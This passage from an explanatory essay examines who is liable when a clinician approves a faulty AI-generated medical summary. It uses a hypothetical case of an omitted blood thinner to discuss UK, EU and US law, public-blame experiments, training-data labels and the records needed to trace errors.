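Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, apply a similar idea to the law. A clinician who became a liability sink would draw legal claims away from everyone else, as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. They compare the clinician to a Tesla driver who must take over when Autopilot gives up control. In many collisions, Autopilot did so less than a second before impact.

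Dr Shah had more control than that driver because she could have opened the cardiology letter before she approved the summary at 9:10. But if the clinic had put 60 summaries in her queue that morning and never told her that the model tended to miss drugs in outside letters, her position would be much closer to the driver's.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* gives four conditions for effective oversight that help separate these cases. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Dr Shah had the authority and a way to intervene. Whether she had the knowledge and time depends on decisions by the clinic and the developer, so the log of her clicks isn't enough to tell. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a Lancet viewpoint, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?*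 (2026), that time pressure and institutional constraints often reduce review to a cursory approval.

### Why patients sue the clinician

Lawton and colleagues explain why patients in England and Wales tend to bring claims against the clinician first. A patient needs less evidence to sue the clinician for negligence than to sue the developer, which would require proving a defect in an opaque product. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, software supplied without hardware may not count as a product. Courts applying the Act also assess a product as it was when the company supplied it, so they don't consider later updates.

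The clinician's employer usually pays, because vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work, but the claim still depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it still matters whom the patient sues, because a lawsuit can harm the clinician personally and professionally even if she pays nothing, and because the developer has little financial reason to fix faults for which others pay.

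A clinician or hospital can ask a court to make the developer contribute to the damages, but must first show that the developer was also liable, which again raises the problem of proving a defect. The developer's contract may also exclude such claims.

### Other ways to divide responsibility

One option is to pool the risk. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to fund insurance together, with premiums based on expected harm. A patient could then be compensated without a long argument over whose mistake it was. The scheme would give developers little reason to improve their models unless premiums rose for those whose models caused more harm.

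*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* favours shared strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence. It also describes enterprise liability, under which a hospital that customises a model can be responsible for the result. This approach would fit a clinic that writes its own prompts or retrains a model on its corrections.

Another approach ties liability to how independently the AI works. Medical Dialogues' *From software to practitioner* describes a licensing proposal by Bressman and colleagues under which the supervising clinician and her institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions. Developers would be liable, including for malpractice, once their models could perform lower-risk functions with some autonomy. Under this proposal, liability for Doctronic's prescription service would move towards the company as physicians stopped reviewing every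 renewal.

Under a rule that a checkpoint shifts liability to the clinic, a developer could keep its own liability low by retaining a checkpoint where clinicians approve nearly everything in a few seconds. The rule would work better if liability shifted only after the developer had shown that reviewers catch a reasonable share of planted errors.

The AMA's framework of 13 October 2026 comes closer to this. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, AI should gain clinical authority through evidence and keep it through performance. Accountability would depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the case of the missing apixaban, the developer knows the model's error rate, the clinic controls the queue and the screen, and Dr Shah decides whether to open the letter.

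*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's liability framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make one party to a contract cover the other's losses. It is voluntary, and the AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from sharing liability.

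On 9 November the AMA went further, announcing that it will seek laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, and to make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable for defective products, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The protection would help the endocrinologist who trusts her own reading of the thyroid scan. But complete protection could also cover a physician who carelessly ignores good advice, and in the Penda trial clinicians often failed to follow red alerts that experts considered appropriate.

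Lawton and colleagues would also change what the AI produces. Instead of recommending insulin, for example, a system could predict the likely results of several treatments, and the clinician and patient would choose among them. The clinician would still be liable for the decision, but it would be her own. This design wouldn't help with a faulty history summary, because the predictions would be based on input that omits the same drug.

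### Whom the public blames

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which people read about a missed diagnosis and rated the hospital's responsibility and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action.

In the first experiment, with 299 participants, mostly from the UK, the average responsibility rating was 5.80 when only AI was involved, 5.10 when a doctor worked with AI and 4.67 when only a doctor was involved. The second, with 602 participants, varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* gives the definitions in the first column. Higher scores mean a stronger reaction against the hospital:

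| Who made the diagnosis | Responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous: AI does the main task with limited oversight | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential: AI answers first and a doctor reviews or builds on it | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive: a doctor combines AI input with her own independent assessment | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

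Interactive work clearly reduced the reaction compared with AI alone for responsibility and complaints, but its effect on legal action could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Autonomous and sequential work made no significant difference on any of the three measures.

A checkpoint where Dr Shah reviews a finished summary is sequential. A hospital that adds this kind of checkpoint may therefore get little protection from public blame, at least if people react to real events as they did to these descriptions. If Dr Shah lists the patient's high-risk drugs before seeing the summary, her work becomes more interactive.

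The experiments measured blame placed on hospitals, not on individual doctors, so they don't test whether clinicians become moral crumple zones. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process, which could tempt a hospital to do so without giving its doctors more time to form an independent view.

### Oversight and liability in European law

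The EU's AI Act puts the main oversight duties on organisations. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or override the output.

Article 26 covers deployers, meaning those who use a system professionally, such as a hospital or a doctor with her own practice. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) lists their main duties. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents immediately. For AI medical devices, both articles apply from 2 August 2028.

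Neither article determines who compensates an injured patient. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) partly covers this for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, with or without hardware, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even without proof of negligence. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects caused by updates it controls.

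The patient must still prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

The Directive also limits how far a clinician's approval can protect a developer. If a defective product and someone else's mistake together cause the harm, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient. Whether the manufacturer can then recover some of the money from the clinic depends on national law. So if the court considered the omission a defect, Dr Shah's approval wouldn't reduce what the developer owed the patient.

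The outcome would depend largely on what counts as a defect. A developer could argue that no one should expect a summary to be complete, especially if the developer instructed the reviewer to check the record. The patient could reply that a summary is of little use if the reviewer still has to read the whole record.

### Human decisions in American state law

US states have mostly regulated particular uses of AI. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that eight states passed laws in 2026 that limit health insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based solely on AI or automated systems. At least five restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed human to provide therapy. California also required health facilities to make sure clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI.

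Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial that an insurer bases on medical necessity, according to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article from a software vendor. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on another source's recommendation.

A name and a time in a log wouldn't prove that the director had done this. As Knight points out, many insurers can show that somebody looked at a case but can't reproduce the data and rules as they stood at that moment.

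These laws don't set a general rule for who pays when a clinician approves a faulty treatment plan. That usually depends on whether the clinician acted with reasonable care under state malpractice law.

### When an approval becomes training data

Dr Shah's 9:10 approval concerned one patient. If the developer uses it as a training label, it can also affect people she will never meet. A doctor's legal duty of care normally covers her own patients, and Dr Shah didn't choose to turn her approval into a training example, so the main responsibility for that choice should lie with whoever made it.

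The arrangement also makes clinicians unpaid labellers. If they edit 200 summaries a month and spend an extra minute explaining each edit, that adds more than three hours of work. Labelling a sealed test set takes far longer. The developer can sell the improved model to other clinics, while the clinicians may end up with only a busier schedule. A fair contract could include payment for their time or a lower price for the clinic, and allow reviewers to refuse labelling that their own patients don't need.

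In practice, what the developer may do with a correction depends more on privacy law and the clinic's contract with the developer than on who owns the correction. Ownership is a poor guide because Dr Shah's edit combines her judgment with the woman's medical facts and the model's draft, and her employer probably controls the document. The contract should say whether the developer can keep the corrections, share them or use them in products for other customers.

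Patients may have agreed to treatment without expecting their records to train a commercial model. *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the American Medical Association wants strong privacy and consent safeguards for AI models. But US privacy rules allow hospitals to use records for their own quality improvement without patients' authorisation, and don't restrict properly de-identified data. EU law requires a specific legal ground for using health data, which doesn't have to be consent.

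If a patient withdraws her permission, the clinic can remove her record from the next training set, but that doesn't remove what version 4.2 has already learned from it. The developer would have to retrain the model without her record to be sure that its influence was gone. Removing her name may not protect her either, because a detailed cardiology letter could still identify her.

Corrections can also become evidence. In a claim about the woman's care, the 12-second approval would suggest that Dr Shah was careless, while the later edit would show that she caught the error before the prescription went out. In a claim by another patient, hundreds of edits restoring drugs from outside letters could show that the developer knew about the fault.

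A reviewer who fears a lawsuit might describe her correction as "updated wording" instead of "blood thinner missing". The vaguer description would protect her very little and make the correction much less useful for training. The clinic could promise not to discipline staff based on corrections alone, but it can't promise that a court will never see them.

### Tracing one omission to a second patient

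Suppose a year later, a man with a sore shoulder visits another clinic. Version 4.2 leaves rivaroxaban, another blood thinner, out of his summary, although an outside letter lists it. A doctor approves the summary and a prescription for naproxen, and the man has a serious bleed.

Investigators discover that the developer's export program took only the first verdict on each summary. Dr Shah's 9:10 approval therefore entered the training data as a correct example, while her 11:40 edit did not. Working backwards from the bleed, they find several people who could have stopped the error:

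| Point in the chain | What happened | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The man's review | The doctor approved the summary and prescription without opening the letter | The doctor, or clinic managers if they left her too little time or hid the letter |
| Release | Version 4.2 still made errors for 10 of the 200 test patients with outside letters, compared with 80 for version 4.1 | The developer's release manager, who could have added a fixed check for blood thinners |
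| Model version | Training included faulty summaries as correct examples | The engineer who approved the frozen data |
| Label | The export program ignored later edits | The data team that wrote or tested the export rule |
| The woman's review | Dr Shah approved the summary after 12 seconds | Dr Shah, or the managers who designed her screen and queue |

Releasing version 4.2 was not obviously unreasonable, since keeping version 4.1 would have meant more errors of the same kind, and the man might have had the same bleed. A better criticism is that the developer knew where version 4.2 still failed and could have warned its reviewers.

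Nobody could show that Dr Shah's approval alone caused the second omission, because one label among thousands rarely changes a model noticeably. The developer could test the effect of the export rule by retraining version 4.2 with the later edits included, then running both models repeatedly on the man's record. If the original usually omits rivaroxaban and the retrained model rarely does, the export rule was probably an important cause. That result would not justify blaming one reviewer for the combined effect of many labels.

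### Records that make the trace possible

The validation record described earlier covers what the reviewer saw, did and changed. The trace needs more, and some of it has to come from the developer:

- how many cases were waiting, and what the clinic had told the reviewer about the model's weaknesses
- which validation became a training label, and which rule or person selected it
- the legal ground for using each patient's record in training
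- the exact data, settings and code behind each model version
- the test results by patient group, the known failures and the name of the person who accepted them
- which clinics received the version, what warnings came with it and which patients' care it affected

Each entry needs an identifier that links it to the next. Otherwise the clinic can show that Dr Shah edited the summary, and the developer can show what it trained on, but nobody can connect the two. The contract should require both organisations to keep those links, even if the clinic changes vendors.

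Clinics also need to keep the records for longer than the six-month minimum in Article 26, which is too short for many claims. The Product Liability Directive generally gives patients three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. A clinic that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence that its reviewer had found the error. Keeping every record for years increases the privacy risk, so the clinic could restrict access to older logs.
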